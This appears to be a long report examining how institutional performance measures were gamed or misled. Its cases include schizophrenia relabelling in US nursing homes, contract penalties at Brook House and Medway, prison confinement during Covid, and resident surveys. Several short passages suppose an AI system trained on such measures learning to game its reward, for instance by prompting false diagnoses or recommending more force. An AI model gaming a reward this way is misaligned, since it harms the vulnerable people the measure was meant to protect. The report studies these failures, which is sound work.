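Members of an expert panel convened by Acumen suggested that people with schizophrenia may simply be living longer, and that more homes may be specialising in psychiatric care. In *Public Reporting of NH Antipsychotic Use*, Lucas, Bowblis and colleagues (2019) compared homes that had to report the measure with homes that were exempt. If longer lives were the whole explanation, diagnoses should have risen in both groups. The researchers found no change immediately after publication began in 2012, but from 2014 the excluded diagnoses became more common in the reporting homes, especially among residents aged 65 and over.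 This is better evidence that the measure itself affected diagnoses, unless the exempt homes differed in some other way that began to matter in 2014. The star rating can't have started the rise, because CMS didn't add the measure to the rating until a year later.

Cai and colleagues studied nearly 3 million long-stay nursing-home residents with dementia from 2011 to 2017, according to Tumolo's *Schizophrenia Codes for Nursing Home Patients With Dementia Grew*. The chance of having a schizophrenia diagnosis rose by 1.9 percentage points for White residents and by a further 1.3 points for Black residents. Diagnoses rose faster for Black residents even within the same home, so differences between homes don't fully explain the gap. In *The Relationship Between Dementia, Race, and Schizophrenia Labeling in Nursing Homes*, Fashaw, Shireman and colleagues (2020) also found that Black residents were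 more likely to have schizophrenia on their forms.

Fashaw and colleagues also compared residents with and without dementia. Between 2011 and 2015, schizophrenia reporting rose by 12.3% among those with dementia and by 9.3% among those without, so most of the increase was common to both groups. A home could gain from relabelling residents in either group, because both count towards the measure, but a general change in diagnosis would produce much the same pattern.

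### Why one large study found little change

Another study appears to contradict these findings. Researchers from Brown University and the University of Michigan examined 13,000 homes from 2009 to 2018, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Brown Study Challenges Common Perceptions of Antipsychotic Use in Nursing Homes* (2024). They looked at newly admitted long-stay residents with dementia. According to McKnight's Senior Living, the share with any of the three excluded diagnoses began at about 2.2% and never exceeded 2.9%. In subgroups followed for two years after admission, new diagnoses stayed below 5%. Adding the measure to the star rating had no significant effect in any group, although for-profit homes used the diagnoses slightly more after 2012. Theresa Shireman, who led the study, concluded that homes had not resorted to making up diagnoses.

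The studies counted different people. The Brown and Michigan team looked at newcomers with dementia and accounted for diagnoses made before they arrived. Cai and colleagues counted long-stay residents with dementia, including people who had been in a home for years and had more time to receive a diagnosis. The inspector general included people without dementia and reported the rise in schizophrenia records that lacked a matching claim. The number of such records can triple while the total grows by only a third.

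The gap also looks bigger because the teams presented their results differently. A rise from 2.2% to 2.9% sounds negligible when stated as 0.7 percentage points, but it is a relative increase of nearly a third. The inspector general reported a similar relative increase, 35%, in all schizophrenia records, though the years and populations differ.

Averages can also hide a few extreme homes. Suppose the inspector general's 99 homes had 120 residents each and unsupported records for 30% of them. Those homes would account for about 3,600 of the 19,009 cases. The other 15,400 would average about one resident per home across the rest of the country. Either group would barely change an average over 13,000 homes, although the change was drastic for the residents of those 99 homes.

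The findings mostly don't conflict, because the typical home changed its diagnoses very little while a small number changed them a lot. Shireman herself supports audits that target only the outliers. But her conclusion is too strong if it means that no home made up diagnoses, because staff at several homes told inspectors that theirs did.

### What staff told inspectors, and what data can show about intent

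The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Nursing Homes Inappropriately Diagnosed Residents with Schizophrenia* (2026) reviews 40 CMS inspections of nursing homes. The inspectors read records, observed care, and interviewed staff, residents and families. One director of nursing told them that "schizophrenia will fix the Quality Measures."

The HHS Office of Inspector General reports that at another home, the published antipsychotic rate fell from over 80% to 5% within a few years while staff systematically added schizophrenia diagnoses. In a home with 100 residents, 80 of them on antipsychotics, staff would have to add the diagnosis to 79 of the 80 to reach 5% by this method alone, leaving only 21 residents counted in the measure.

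Staff at some homes printed lists of residents who took antipsychotics without a schizophrenia diagnosis and gave them to clinicians. One nurse practitioner added the diagnosis to dozens of records in a single day. Staff at several homes sent CMS "corrections" that replaced accurate assessments with false ones. Company officials told staff at two homes to diagnose schizophrenia in anyone on an antipsychotic who had any of the more than 200 conditions under a "schizophrenia umbrella", including epilepsy and coma.

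Staff in some homes described alerts in the electronic health record that flagged residents taking an antipsychotic without a schizophrenia diagnosis and prompted nurses to add one. The inspectors' accounts don't suggest that these alerts came from a learning system. But a system that was rewarded for a low published rate of antipsychotic use, and could prompt staff about missing diagnoses, could arrive at the same alert by trial and error.

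The false labels harmed residents in ways the measure could not capture. Staff sometimes attributed symptoms of infection to schizophrenia before anyone had properly examined the resident. Residents with dementia missed out on dementia care, including non-drug approaches. Homes often didn't tell families about the diagnosis. One court-appointed guardian learned of it from an inspector, a month before she had to report to the court on the resident's condition.

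These inspections can't show how common the practice is. The inspector general chose the 40 from inspections made between 2018 and 2021, partly because they included citations for inappropriately adding schizophrenia diagnoses. The inspector general did not independently check the inspectors' findings. CMS replied that its own inspections had found the problems and that it had already dealt with them.

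The statistical studies cover many more homes but can't show why a home recorded a diagnosis. A schizophrenia record without a matching claim might come from a manager protecting a star rating, an untrained nurse ticking the wrong box, or a hospital that failed to pass on a real diagnosis. A comparison group, like the one Lucas and colleagues used, can show that a measure changed what homes recorded on average, but not whether homes deliberately falsified records or gradually lowered their standards.

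False diagnoses of schizophrenia may often be made without any clear intent to commit fraud. Amber Givens, a director of nursing interviewed by AAPACN, an association for nurses in this sector, describes an overworked doctor who asks a nurse for her opinion. The nurse asks about schizophrenia because she has been watching the home's antipsychotic figures, and the doctor lets himself be talked into the diagnosis, though neither of them fully understands the criteria for it.

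Some records can help show whether false diagnoses were deliberate. Schizophrenia usually appears in the teens or early adulthood, so a cluster of new cases among people in their eighties needs explaining. A run of retroactive corrections that all add the same diagnosis is harder to attribute to chance or confusion, particularly if homes with the same owner show the same pattern. Even so, proving that someone knew a diagnosis was false usually requires an email, an instruction or an admission.

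An AI system trained on the published rate would learn equally from honest mistakes and deliberate lies.

### Antipsychotic use fell, but other drug use rose

At least part of the fall in antipsychotic use was real and not a result of relabelling. The HHS Office of Inspector General used pharmacy claims to measure antipsychotic prescribing among all long-stay residents aged 65 and over, including those with a schizophrenia diagnosis, so false diagnoses couldn't lower the rate. It fell from 31% in 2011 to 22% in 2019. The inspector general thinks CMS's monitoring probably contributed, although there was no comparison group.

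Over the same years, the share of residents prescribed anticonvulsants rose from 28% to 40%. Doctors also use these epilepsy drugs for nerve pain and sometimes to stabilise mood, and several carry serious warnings. The share prescribed any psychotropic drug, one that affects mental processes and behaviour, stayed at about 80%. Under CMS guidance for inspectors, use of other psychotropics shouldn't rise while a home is cutting antipsychotics, unless there is a clinical reason.

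That pattern fits substitution, where a home swaps a counted sedative for an uncounted one. It doesn't prove substitution, because the inspector general didn't review medical records and couldn't tell why doctors had prescribed the drugs. The residents who came off antipsychotics may not be the ones who started anticonvulsants.

*Off-Label Initiation of Gabapentin and Valproic Acid Among Long-Stay Nursing Home Residents* covers two anticonvulsants in more detail. Among residents with dementia who started gabapentin, 83% had no officially approved reason for it on record. The figure was slightly higher, 87%, among residents without dementia, which makes the 83% less suspicious. Nearly all the residents without an approved reason had a pain diagnosis, so many of these prescriptions may have been attempts to treat pain, though a resident can have a pain diagnosis and still receive a drug to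 keep her quiet. The gabapentin result doesn't carry over to valproic acid, which doctors use for bipolar disorder as well as epilepsy.

CMS could extend the measure to all psychotropic drugs. This would expose substitution, but it would also count against a home that treated nerve pain with gabapentin.

The measure also doesn't capture how long people stay on a drug. Shireman, Roma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of national partnership to improve dementia care on antipsychotic use duration*, followed 38,275 long-stay residents with dementia and no excluded diagnosis who started an antipsychotic between 2010 and 2017. Within the first six months, treatment lasted an average of 125.9 days before the 2012 reforms and about 120.5 days afterwards. After adjustment for differences between residents and homes, people who started after the reforms were somewhat more likely to stop within six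 months. But more than half were still taking the drug at that point, even though homes are supposed to reduce doses and stop treatment once symptoms subside, under CMS guidance.

The published national rate fell by 39% between 2011 and 2021, from 23.9% to 14.5%, while duration changed little. This suggests that homes reduced the share of residents taking the drug much more than the length of time residents took it. A resident counts the same whether she has been sedated for a week or a year, so a shorter course improves the rate only if it ends before the next assessment window.

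### Audits and the move to claims data

CMS began special on-site inspections for false schizophrenia records in 2016 and added routine remote audits in early 2023. In the pilot audits, it found residents who had not had a thorough psychiatric evaluation and whose occasional difficult behaviour came from dementia. LeadingAge New York's *Erroneous Coding for Schizophrenia a Major Concern* describes the penalties. A home that fails an audit drops to one star for its quality measures for six months, which lowers its overall rating by one star. CMS also does not publish the home's antipsychotic figure for a year.

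The audits target homes with unusually high rates of new schizophrenia diagnoses, according to LeadingAge. This approach works for finding the most extreme homes, but a home that relabels one or two residents a year is unlikely to stand out. The rough calculation above suggests that such homes could account for most of the unsupported records.

CMS has also changed the measure. Since 28 January 2026, it has supplemented the homes' forms with Medicare and Medicaid claims and records from private Medicare plans. The main effects, according to CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025), are that CMS now counts antipsychotics that a home left off its form or that a resident took outside the seven-day window, and checks the claims for the diagnoses that exempt residents from the measure. In the data CMS used to compare the two versions, national antipsychotic use was 14.64% under the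 old measure and 16.98% under the new one. The difference combines unreported drugs with rejected diagnoses, so it doesn't show how many diagnoses were false.

The new version needed correcting within months because, according to AHCA/NCAL's *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User’s Guide*, it had wrongly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia against their nursing homes. CMS made the correction in April 2026 and reported that it had little effect on ratings.

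Checking claims makes the simplest kind of relabelling harder, because a nurse can no longer remove someone from the measure by ticking a box. But it may not stop a doctor willing to put a false diagnosis on a claim. In the 2026 review, one medical director had diagnosed a 77-year-old with schizophrenia without seeing or evaluating the patient. If a doctor like that also bills for treating schizophrenia, the claim will match the form.

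Homes also still have an incentive to relabel residents. CMS sets the scoring thresholds by dividing homes into ten equal groups by antipsychotic rate, so a home that actually reduces its use can score worse than one that relabels its residents. The new measure still leaves out anticonvulsants.

The HHS Office of Inspector General has suggested further checks, including counts of new schizophrenia diagnoses and of retroactive changes to assessments. These would serve as balancing measures, which get worse if a home improves its main measure by harmful means. The office lists all three of its 2026 recommendations as unimplemented, and the next update is due in May 2027.

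### Hospital falls and the cost of staying in bed

The exclusion for schizophrenia let nursing homes improve the figure without changing anyone's treatment. Hospitals can harm patients by keeping fall counts low, even when no one falsifies a record. A patient who never gets out of bed is unlikely to fall, but she loses strength and may go home less able to walk.

In 2008 CMS classified falls in hospital as events that should never happen and stopped paying hospitals for the extra treatment that falls require. It also fines hospitals that perform poorly on injuries from falls. According to *Alarm with care*, the plan for a trial of ways to reduce alarm use, hospitals responded by relying more on unproven methods such as bed and chair alarms, which alert staff when a patient tries to get up.

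*How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* found 13 American hospital studies of how people perceive these alarms from the decade after 2008, and none from the decade before. This shift in research interest is only indirect evidence about what happened on wards.

Mobilisation alarms may not reduce falls. A meta-analysis cited in *Mobilisation Alarm Use in Hospitals and Alignment With Person‐Centred Practice* found no significant reduction when hospitals used alarms alone. Some patients find the alarms restrictive, while others find them reassuring. Up to 52% of alerts are false, and responding to them takes staff time that could have gone into helping patients walk.

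The payment rule could plausibly have led hospitals to keep patients in bed more, but an increase in alarms doesn't prove that patients walked less. A convincing study would need to measure steps or hours out of bed before and after 2008, preferably also at hospitals the rule didn't cover. It would also need to follow patients after discharge, when the hospital stops counting their falls, because a week in bed may leave them weak enough to fall at home.

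## Inquiries and official statistics from prisons and detention centres

The British government pays private companies to run some of its prisons, immigration removal centres and secure centres for children. Under a performance contract, the company receives a regular fee and loses some of it for each failure on an agreed list. The company often has to report these failures itself. Nursing homes that fill in their own assessment forms have a similar conflict of interest, but here each reported failure reduces the company's fee. The evidence below comes from human institutions, not AI systems.

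Suppose a failure carries a fine of *P*, and officials have a probability *q* of discovering it if the company keeps quiet. If they also charge an extra fine *F* for concealment, keeping quiet costs *q*(*P* + *F*) on average, while reporting costs *P*. Reporting is cheaper only if

*F* > *P*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

If officials discover one in twenty hidden failures, reporting a failure costs a company less than hiding it only when the extra fine for hiding is more than 19 times the original fine. Without an extra fine, hiding is cheaper unless discovery is certain. This calculation leaves out honesty and the fear of losing the contract, which may be the main reasons companies report failures at all.

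### Brook House

Brook House, at Gatwick, is an immigration removal centre where the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, holds people it may deport. The security company G4S ran it until 2020. In September 2017 the BBC programme *Panorama* broadcast footage of staff mistreating detained people, and a public inquiry later examined the period from April to August that year.

The contract had 30 performance measures. These are some of the deductions listed in the Brook House Inquiry's *The operation of Brook House*, at June 2017 values:

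| Failure | Deduction |
| --- | --- |
| Escape from the centre | £30,000 per person |
| Death by self-harm, if staff failed to follow procedures | £10,000 |
| Injury by self-harm that needs healthcare, if staff failed to follow procedures | £692 |
| Substantiated complaint of assault, racial abuse, or lost or damaged property | £519 |
| Any other substantiated complaint about staff | £173 |
| Improper use of force | No specific deduction |

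If a developer used this list as a reward, one escape would count as much as three deaths or 43 injuries. A death would carry no penalty if staff had followed procedures. Force would be penalised only if the person subjected to it complained and someone upheld the complaint, so a system that recommended more force to prevent escapes would score well. The inquiry concluded that the penalties put security ahead of care. G4S's managing director for custody and detention told the inquiry he thought the penalties for an escape and a death showed misplaced priorities.

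The deductions were also small. G4S lost £32,154 over the five months, about 0.6% of its fees. Understaffing accounted for £2,206 of this, according to the Brook House Inquiry's *The Home Office contract performance management*. Between June and August, G4S incurred penalties for understaffing on 13 occasions, nearly all at weekends, and on four of them it supplied 90% or less of the required officer hours. The weekend minimum was 655 hours a day, so those four occasions left at least 260 hours unfilled. Even counting only those hours, the fines come to less than £8.50 per missing hour, which was probably less than G4S saved in wages.

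The staffing measure was crude, and the penalty for failing it was small. It added up officers' hours over 24 hours, regardless of where or when they worked. One manager told the inquiry that every couple of months he had been the only manager looking after four wings.

Detained people harmed themselves 60 times in the five months, and four of these acts needed treatment outside the centre. None of the 60 led to a performance report or a penalty. The contract penalised self-harm only when staff had failed to follow procedures. That condition is reasonable, since staff can do everything right and still not prevent an injury, but it required checking what staff had done, and the Home Office did not do this adequately.

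In July 2017, staff found a man unconscious in his cell with a ligature around his neck. The manager who responded admitted he should have checked for a ligature immediately but took about two minutes. He did not declare the delay a failure, so G4S did not report it. Witnesses disagreed about whether it would have counted as a failure. A G4S manager thought an individual error probably would, while the Home Office's contract monitor seemed to have in mind only cases such as overdue training or a missing care plan.

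The Home Office argued that the lack of penalties showed the contract's test for failure was too high. The inquiry replied that, without proper checks, nobody could tell whether the high test or poor monitoring was the cause. An AI system trained on the performance reports would have the same problem, because its data would show 60 acts of self-harm and no failures by staff.

After the broadcast, the Home Office and G4S counted 84 incidents in the programme, some of them different aspects of the same event. The Home Office decided that the contract had required G4S to report only four, because abusive language and improper force were not performance measures in themselves. G4S and the Home Office already knew about most of the uses of force shown, but G4S could have honestly reported every failure listed in the contract without most of the 84 incidents appearing in the figures.

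Stacie Dean, a former head of the neighbouring Tinsley House centre, alleged in a grievance in January 2017 that there had been some deliberate under-reporting to the Home Office. The inquiry's criticism of the monitoring doesn't depend on this allegation.

Home Office staff on site had a target of seven hours of contract monitoring a week, but mostly had time only for meetings. The official who managed the compliance team accepted that G4S had a financial reason not to report its own failures, and said the Home Office relied on the company's "honesty and integrity". He could not say whether 60 acts of self-harm was a good or bad figure, because he had nothing to compare it with.

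Serco took over Brook House in 2020 under a contract that the Home Office describes as more focused on welfare. Compliance still depends partly on the company's own audits, according to the Brook House Inquiry's *The contract to run Brook House*. The inquiry recommended that the Home Office check self-reported information and penalise inadequate reporting. In the formula above, the checks raise *q* and the penalties raise *F*.

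### Medway

Medway Secure Training Centre in Kent held children aged 12 to 17, and G4S ran it under a contract with the Youth Justice Board, a public body. In January 2016 *Panorama* broadcast undercover footage of staff mistreating children there. The justice secretary appointed a four-member improvement board, which visited eight times in two months. *Final Report of the Board's Advice to Secretary of State for Justice* (Holden, Allen and colleagues, 2016) found that G4S incurred a penalty if a child had an implement that could cause harm, but not if the child self-harmed.

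The Youth Justice Board worried that fining G4S for self-harm would make staff too averse to risk. However, G4S faced a penalty if staff did not follow the plan they had written for a vulnerable child. The improvement board concluded that managers tried to avoid penalties by making sure children had nothing they could use to hurt themselves.

The most vulnerable children were under constant watch in nearly bare rooms and wore anti-suicide clothing. Policy in adult prisons already required staff to remove possessions as little as possible and to use special clothing only as a last resort. Children told the board that staff emptied rooms and locked bathroom doors even after scratches on the arms. One child described a boy who spoke no English, didn't know where his family was, and had been left alone with nothing.

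Taking away dangerous objects can save a life, and the board accepted that this might be necessary in an acute crisis. It objected that staff did not distinguish between a crisis and other times. Self-harm at Medway was relatively low, so anyone who looked only at the count would have seen little wrong. But staff paid more attention to what children had in their rooms than to how they felt. This fits the definition of suppression, because the means of self-harm were gone but the distress remained. The board based its view on interviews, documents and visits, and did not measure the children's distress.

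The contract also carried a penalty for providing less than 25 hours of education a week, so managers would not let children see a psychologist during school hours. G4S had corrected this by the time of the report, but the board thought it had taken too long.

Some of the most serious claims about Medway concern false records. In the *Panorama* footage, staff discussed falsifying records so that G4S would avoid fines. The Youth Justice Board also gave the improvement board 35 whistle-blowing documents from the previous seven years. The documents came from parents, professionals and staff, and concerned several G4S-run centres. A common allegation was that managers encouraged staff to falsify records to avoid penalties. Nick Hardwick, then chief inspector of prisons, believed the practice was common.

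The similarity of letters from different places makes the allegations more credible, although people who write such letters aren't a representative sample of staff. Holden and colleagues considered it outside their remit to investigate or substantiate former employees' claims, but they endorsed the main conclusions of a Ministry of Justice analysis of these contracts. It found that the government relied heavily on data from the contractor, with no robust independent check, and so could not successfully detect or challenge under-reporting. This finding does not show how many incidents went unreported.

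Complaints should have provided a second source. One board member examined all 14 safeguarding referrals to the local council between February and October 2015. The council had substantiated none of them, so a measure of substantiated complaints would have given Medway a perfect score for those months. In every case, the reason was that no CCTV footage supported the child's account. The average case took three months, longer than some children stayed. The Youth Justice Board's monitor at Medway couldn't view CCTV unless someone else logged in for her.

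Many other people visited Medway, but they often relied on each other's assessments. Before the broadcast, the local safeguarding body based its judgement largely on an inspection report that rated the centre "good". After the broadcast, the Youth Justice Board was reassured because the Children's Commissioner had raised no new concerns, but it had told her before her visit that it considered the centre safe. Her staff did speak to 17 children, so her view had some independent basis. Still, two bodies that rely on each other for reassurance provide less evidence than two that investigate separately.

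Medway also complicates the case for heavier penalties. A senior G4S executive told the board that staff dealt with incidents themselves because G4S and the Youth Justice Board were too quick to discipline or dismiss people. A care worker who can lose her job for a mistake has her own reason not to record it, whatever the company prefers. A heavier penalty for the mistake itself therefore encourages concealment, although an extra penalty for concealing it encourages reporting.

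### Confinement and the pandemic figures

Prisons can also reduce assaults without falsifying records, by keeping people apart. Prisons across England and Wales did this during the Covid-19 pandemic to stop infection, not to improve their safety figures, so the period gives some indication of how confinement affects incident counts. Most prisons ran a very restricted regime for nine months of 2020, according to Russell Webster, who writes summaries of official crime and justice statistics.

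Russell Webster reports that assaults fell by 27% to 24,407 in the year to September 2020. About half of that year came before the restrictions, so the annual figure understates the drop. His quarterly figures imply that assaults fell by 39%, from an average of roughly 7,450 a quarter in the six months before April 2020 to roughly 4,550 between April and June. Government statisticians expected that reduced contact between people had contributed.

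Assaults per prisoner can fall because prisoners spend less time together, even if they get on no better. Suppose, with invented hours, that time out of cell fell from six hours a day to one and a half, and that all assaults happened outside cells. A 39% fall in assaults would then mean that assaults per hour out of cell had more than doubled. This is a simplification, since cellmates can assault each other too, but it shows why a count should come with a measure of how much contact people had.

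In 2020, after allowing for the smaller prison population, the rate of self-harm fell by 13% in men's prisons and rose by 13% in women's. *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales* reports that in the year to June 2021 the rate fell by 13% for men and rose by 16% for women. The total number of incidents still fell by 13% that year, because most happen in men's prisons. A system rewarded for lowering the total would therefore have been rewarded even though the rate for women rose.

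The figures for women need to be read carefully because a few people account for many of the incidents. The second row of this table shows incidents per woman who self-harmed. For the two earlier years, the third row gives estimates calculated by dividing the first row by the second.

| Women's prisons | Year to September 2019 | Year to September 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-harm incidents per 1,000 prisoners | 3,016 | 3,557 | 5,730 |
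| Incidents per woman who self-harmed | 9.4 | 10.0 | 17.1 |
| Women who self-harmed, per 1,000 prisoners | about 321 | about 356 | 336 |

Between 2019 and 2020, most of the increase in self-harm came from more women self-harming, as one would expect if distress had become more widespread. By 2025 the rate of incidents had nearly doubled from its 2019 level. The proportion of women who self-harmed had risen only slightly, and almost all of the increase came from more incidents per woman who self-harmed. It would be a mistake to treat the whole rise as a lasting effect of the lockdown.

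Even the rise during the restrictions is hard to interpret. Women's self-harm fell by 19% between the third and fourth quarters of 2020. Between April and June 2021, women's self-harm rose by 47% from the previous quarter, men's by 8% and assaults by 11%, according to Russell Webster. Prisons were gradually relaxing restrictions during 2021. One would expect assaults to rise if reduced contact had been keeping them down. The jump in women's self-harm is harder to explain if confinement was the main cause, though distress could outlast the restrictions, and a few women can change a quarterly figure a lot.

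Several other things changed with the restrictions:

- **Who was in prison:** courts did less work, so fewer newly sentenced people arrived. A change in the population can alter rates even if nobody's behaviour changes.
- **What staff saw:** officers may miss an injury behind a locked door, or may notice more when they check each cell. Either would affect the record.
- **The pandemic itself:** prisoners were afraid of infection and worried about their families, which could increase self-harm even without longer hours in a cell.

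Any judgement of the Covid-19 restrictions also has to consider deaths. *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales* records 408 deaths in prison custody in the year to March 2021, 42% more than the year before. Self-inflicted deaths hardly changed, falling from 82 to 79. Covid-19 contributed to a record number of deaths in the first quarter of 2021, and might have killed more people without isolation. That could have justified the restrictions even if they harmed prisoners' mental health.

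By 2025 the assault rate was 360 per 1,000 prisoners, up from 299 in the year to September 2020, according to the April 2026 edition of *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales*. The self-harm rate for men was 631 per 1,000, almost the same as the 635 recorded in the year to September 2019. The self-harm rate for men and women combined reached a new peak of 899 per 1,000 in the year to March 2025, according to *Safety in Custody Statistics, England and Wales*, and then fell. The statisticians warn that figures from 2020 to 2022 are not properly comparable with other periods.

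These bulletins count deaths, self-harm and assaults, but not the hours people spend locked in cells. The prisons inspectorate surveys prisoners about this. In 2025–26, 34% of men and 15% of women said they spent more than 22 hours a day locked up on weekdays, according to The Justice Gap's *Prisoners locked up 22 hours a day as drugs spread through jails*. The inspectorate found that time out of cell had still not recovered from the pandemic.

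Prisoners spent long hours in their cells in those years, yet inspectors found that violence had increased in two-thirds of the men's prisons they inspected. Charlie Taylor, the chief inspector, described the lack of regular, purposeful activity as a key factor in rising drug use and violence. If he is right, confinement can reduce assaults in the first months but contribute to them later, and a system judged on one quarter's figures would learn only about the reduction. However, governors may also keep prisoners in their cells for longer because a prison is already violent or short of staff.

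Rules that limit confinement don't always prevent it. In 2016 G4S wanted to relax a rule that children in secure training centres could spend no more than three hours a day confined to their rooms. LBC's *Youth custody 'churning out angry adults', psychologist warns after damning report* says that a decade later, inspectors at Oakhill secure training centre found that staff had separated children from others for several days, although separation should normally last no more than three hours.

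### Contract and federal prisons in the United States

A comparison of two groups of US prisons shows how hard it can be to interpret a higher count. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Monitoring of Contract Prisons* (2016) used data from fiscal years 2011 to 2014 to compare 14 prisons that private companies ran for the federal government with 14 that the government ran itself. Except for the totals, the figures in the table are monthly averages per 10,000 inmates.

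| Measure | Contract prisons | Federal prisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobile phones found (total) | 4,849 | 400 |
| Assaults on inmates | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| Assaults on staff | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| Full and partial lockdowns (total) | 101 | 11 |
| Positive drug tests | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| Grievances in eight selected categories | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| All grievances | 72.6 | 121.5 |

The higher assault counts may well mean that the contract prisons were more dangerous. The phone counts are harder to interpret, because staff only find phones if they look for them. The inspector general did not compare how the two groups of prisons searched, and could not determine whether more finds meant more phones, better searching or both.

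Two prisons accounted for 82% of the phones found in the contract group. At Big Springs, which stood near a public road, people threw phones over the fence. Finds there fell from 1,068 in 2012 to 331 in 2014, and an official said that a tall net installed in 2013 had reduced the number of phones getting in. At Adams County, finds rose from 8 in 2011 to 561 in 2014. The operator attributed the increase to measures it took after a riot in 2012, when it added gates and security staff and controlled inmates' movements more closely. Better security may therefore explain both the fall at Big Springs and the rise at Adams County. A system rewarded for fewer phone finds would have learned to avoid the measures taken at Adams County.

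An assault is harder to miss than a hidden phone, but someone still has to record it. D. Ray James, a contract prison, recorded 114 assaults on staff in 2012 and one in 2014. In the autumn of 2012, the Bureau of Prisons had warned the prison's operator that it might end the contract. An official said that the operator then changed personnel and that the prison's performance noticeably improved. The improvement may have been real, but the threat of losing a contract also gives an operator a strong reason to record fewer assaults. The inspector general reported no evidence of concealment at D. Ray James, and we can't tell from the two figures alone whether assaults fell or only the recording of them did.

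The grievance figures depend heavily on what counts as an incident. The inspector general selected eight categories related to safety, such as medical care, food and complaints about staff. Contract prisons had more grievances in these categories but far fewer overall. Fewer grievances could mean better treatment or more difficulty complaining, and surveys and interviews can help show which.

In this comparison of American prisons, lockdowns were associated with higher assault rates, whereas assaults fell during the British lockdowns. The American prisons often imposed lockdowns because of fights, assaults or protests. An AI system trained to compare the American prisons might infer that lockdowns cause assaults, while one trained on British data from 2020 might infer that they prevent them. Neither system could determine from the counts alone what effect a lockdown would have in a particular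 prison.

The two groups of prisons also held different populations. Inmates in the contract prisons were mostly foreign citizens, and 72% came from Mexico. In the selected federal prisons, about 12% of inmates were non-US citizens. The Bureau of Prisons argued that differences in language, culture and location could affect the figures. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General accepted that it could not determine their effect and recommended further study.

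### Mechanism and frequency

Inquiries are most useful for explaining how a favourable figure was produced. Investigators can read contracts, question witnesses and compare what staff did with what they recorded. At Brook House, this showed why 60 acts of self-harm could occur without anyone checking for failures. The American inspector general's team found a practice that none of the measures in the table counted. Two of the three contract prisons it visited were putting new inmates in segregation units, normally used for discipline or protection, because they had no ordinary beds free. After the team told the head of the Bureau of Prisons, he ordered these inmates to be moved out of segregation.

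Inquiries are much worse at establishing how often these things happen. The government investigated Brook House and Medway because of a television broadcast, so both centres are likely to be worse than average. We can't calculate a rate from the 84 incidents at Brook House either, because programme makers chose the footage and some incidents overlapped. The 60 acts of self-harm without a report may not all be concealed failures, since nobody knows in how many of them staff had broken procedures.

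A proper estimate would need a random sample of centres and a record of incidents that the operators don't control, such as healthcare notes or CCTV footage. Auditors could then count how many of those incidents the operators had reported. Auditors of American nursing homes made a similar comparison between hospital claims for serious falls and the homes' own reports. The sample would have to be fairly large. Even if the operators had reported all of 60 randomly chosen incidents, the true unreported share could still plausibly be as high as 5%.

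## Surveys and interview studies of people in care or custody

Healthcare notes and CCTV footage can show that someone got hurt, but they reveal little about whether a person feels safe or lonely. Institutions therefore also run surveys and invite complaints. But the people who respond depend on the institution for food, medicine or a release date, and that affects what they report. The evidence below comes from human institutions, not AI systems.

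Suppose a care worker asks a nursing-home resident, "Are you happy with your care?" He says yes, although staff often leave him waiting an hour for help to reach the toilet. He may still be happy. If he isn't, his answer has four likely explanations. He may be showing acquiescence, the tendency to say yes or agree regardless of the question. He may feel grateful, or think it isn't his place to criticise. He may fear that staff will retaliate. Or he may be unable to report the problem because he can't remember the waits or find the words.

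Two more questions would separate some of these explanations, at least in a tidy case:

| Why he said yes | The same worker asks, "Are you unhappy with your care?" | An outsider he trusts asks the original question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He is happy | No | Yes |
| Acquiescence | Yes | Yes |
| Deference or gratitude | No | Probably yes |
| Fear of retaliation | No | No |
| He has forgotten the waits | No | Yes |

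A man who is happy, a man who is grateful and a man who has forgotten having to wait give the same answers. Researchers would have to ask about particular events soon after they happened, or time the waits, to tell these men apart.

### Acquiescence and the interview

Since the 1980s, many psychologists have believed that people with intellectual disabilities are especially prone to acquiescence. *Questioning the answer*, a study of conversations with young people with intellectual disabilities, sums up the idea as "if in doubt, say yes".

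Researchers can test for acquiescence by asking opposite questions and counting contradictions. Suppose 100 residents answer yes or no, and 82 say yes to "Are you happy here?" while 58 say yes to "Are you unhappy here?" With 140 yeses from 100 people, at least 40 people said yes to both. If exactly 40 did, then 42 were consistently happy and 18 consistently unhappy. In that case, a home that asked only the first question would report 82% satisfaction, but the true figure could be anywhere from 42% to 82%, even if all the consistent answers were honest.

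When someone contradicts himself in an interview, the contradiction alone doesn't show why. *Questioning the answer* describes a line of research that attributes such contradictions to the interview at least as much as to the person. For example, a man might say no, then switch to yes when the interviewer repeats the question to be sure, because he assumes his first answer was wrong. This looks like acquiescence on the form, but a more confident person might do the same in an exam.

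Kilsby, Bennert and Beyer (2002), in *Measuring and reducing acquiescence in vocational profiling procedures for first time job-seekers*, note that an interviewer who dominates the conversation can encourage acquiescence, as can the wording and order of the questions. *Methodological issues in interviewing and using self-report questionnaires* (2001) lists judgements of quantity, generalisations and qualifying words among the things that make questions hard to answer. "How often do you usually feel fairly safe?" contains all three, and someone may have to guess at an answer even if they could easily answer "Did anyone shout at you this morning?"

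The remedy for acquiescence depends on its cause. If it were a fixed trait, researchers could do little except discount the answers, but if the interview produces much of it, better questions should improve them. Both explanations can be partly true, since a hard question distorts the answers more when the person finds language difficult.

### High ratings despite unmet needs

In 2020 an Australian public inquiry into aged care published a survey of about 400 care-home residents. Broomham's *One-third of aged care residents say their care needs are not met* reports that a third said the home wasn't meeting their care needs, yet residents rated their quality of life as high. Flinders University's *Research with real impact* (2020) reports that only about a quarter felt their needs were always met.

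These answers are compatible, because quality of life also depends on family, friends and health, and "always" is a strict standard. But if a developer used the quality-of-life rating as a reward, the AI system would receive little extra reward for meeting the unmet needs.

Residents may also rate poor care generously. *The Connecticut Long Term Care Ombudsman Program* (Reed, Robison and Smith, 2009) quotes a researcher called Simmons, who thought there was a good chance that very old and frail residents, most of whom are women, would report high satisfaction with substandard care. Simmons inferred this from the general tendency of older people, and women in particular, to report more satisfaction with healthcare than younger people do, not from a comparison of residents' ratings with the care they received.

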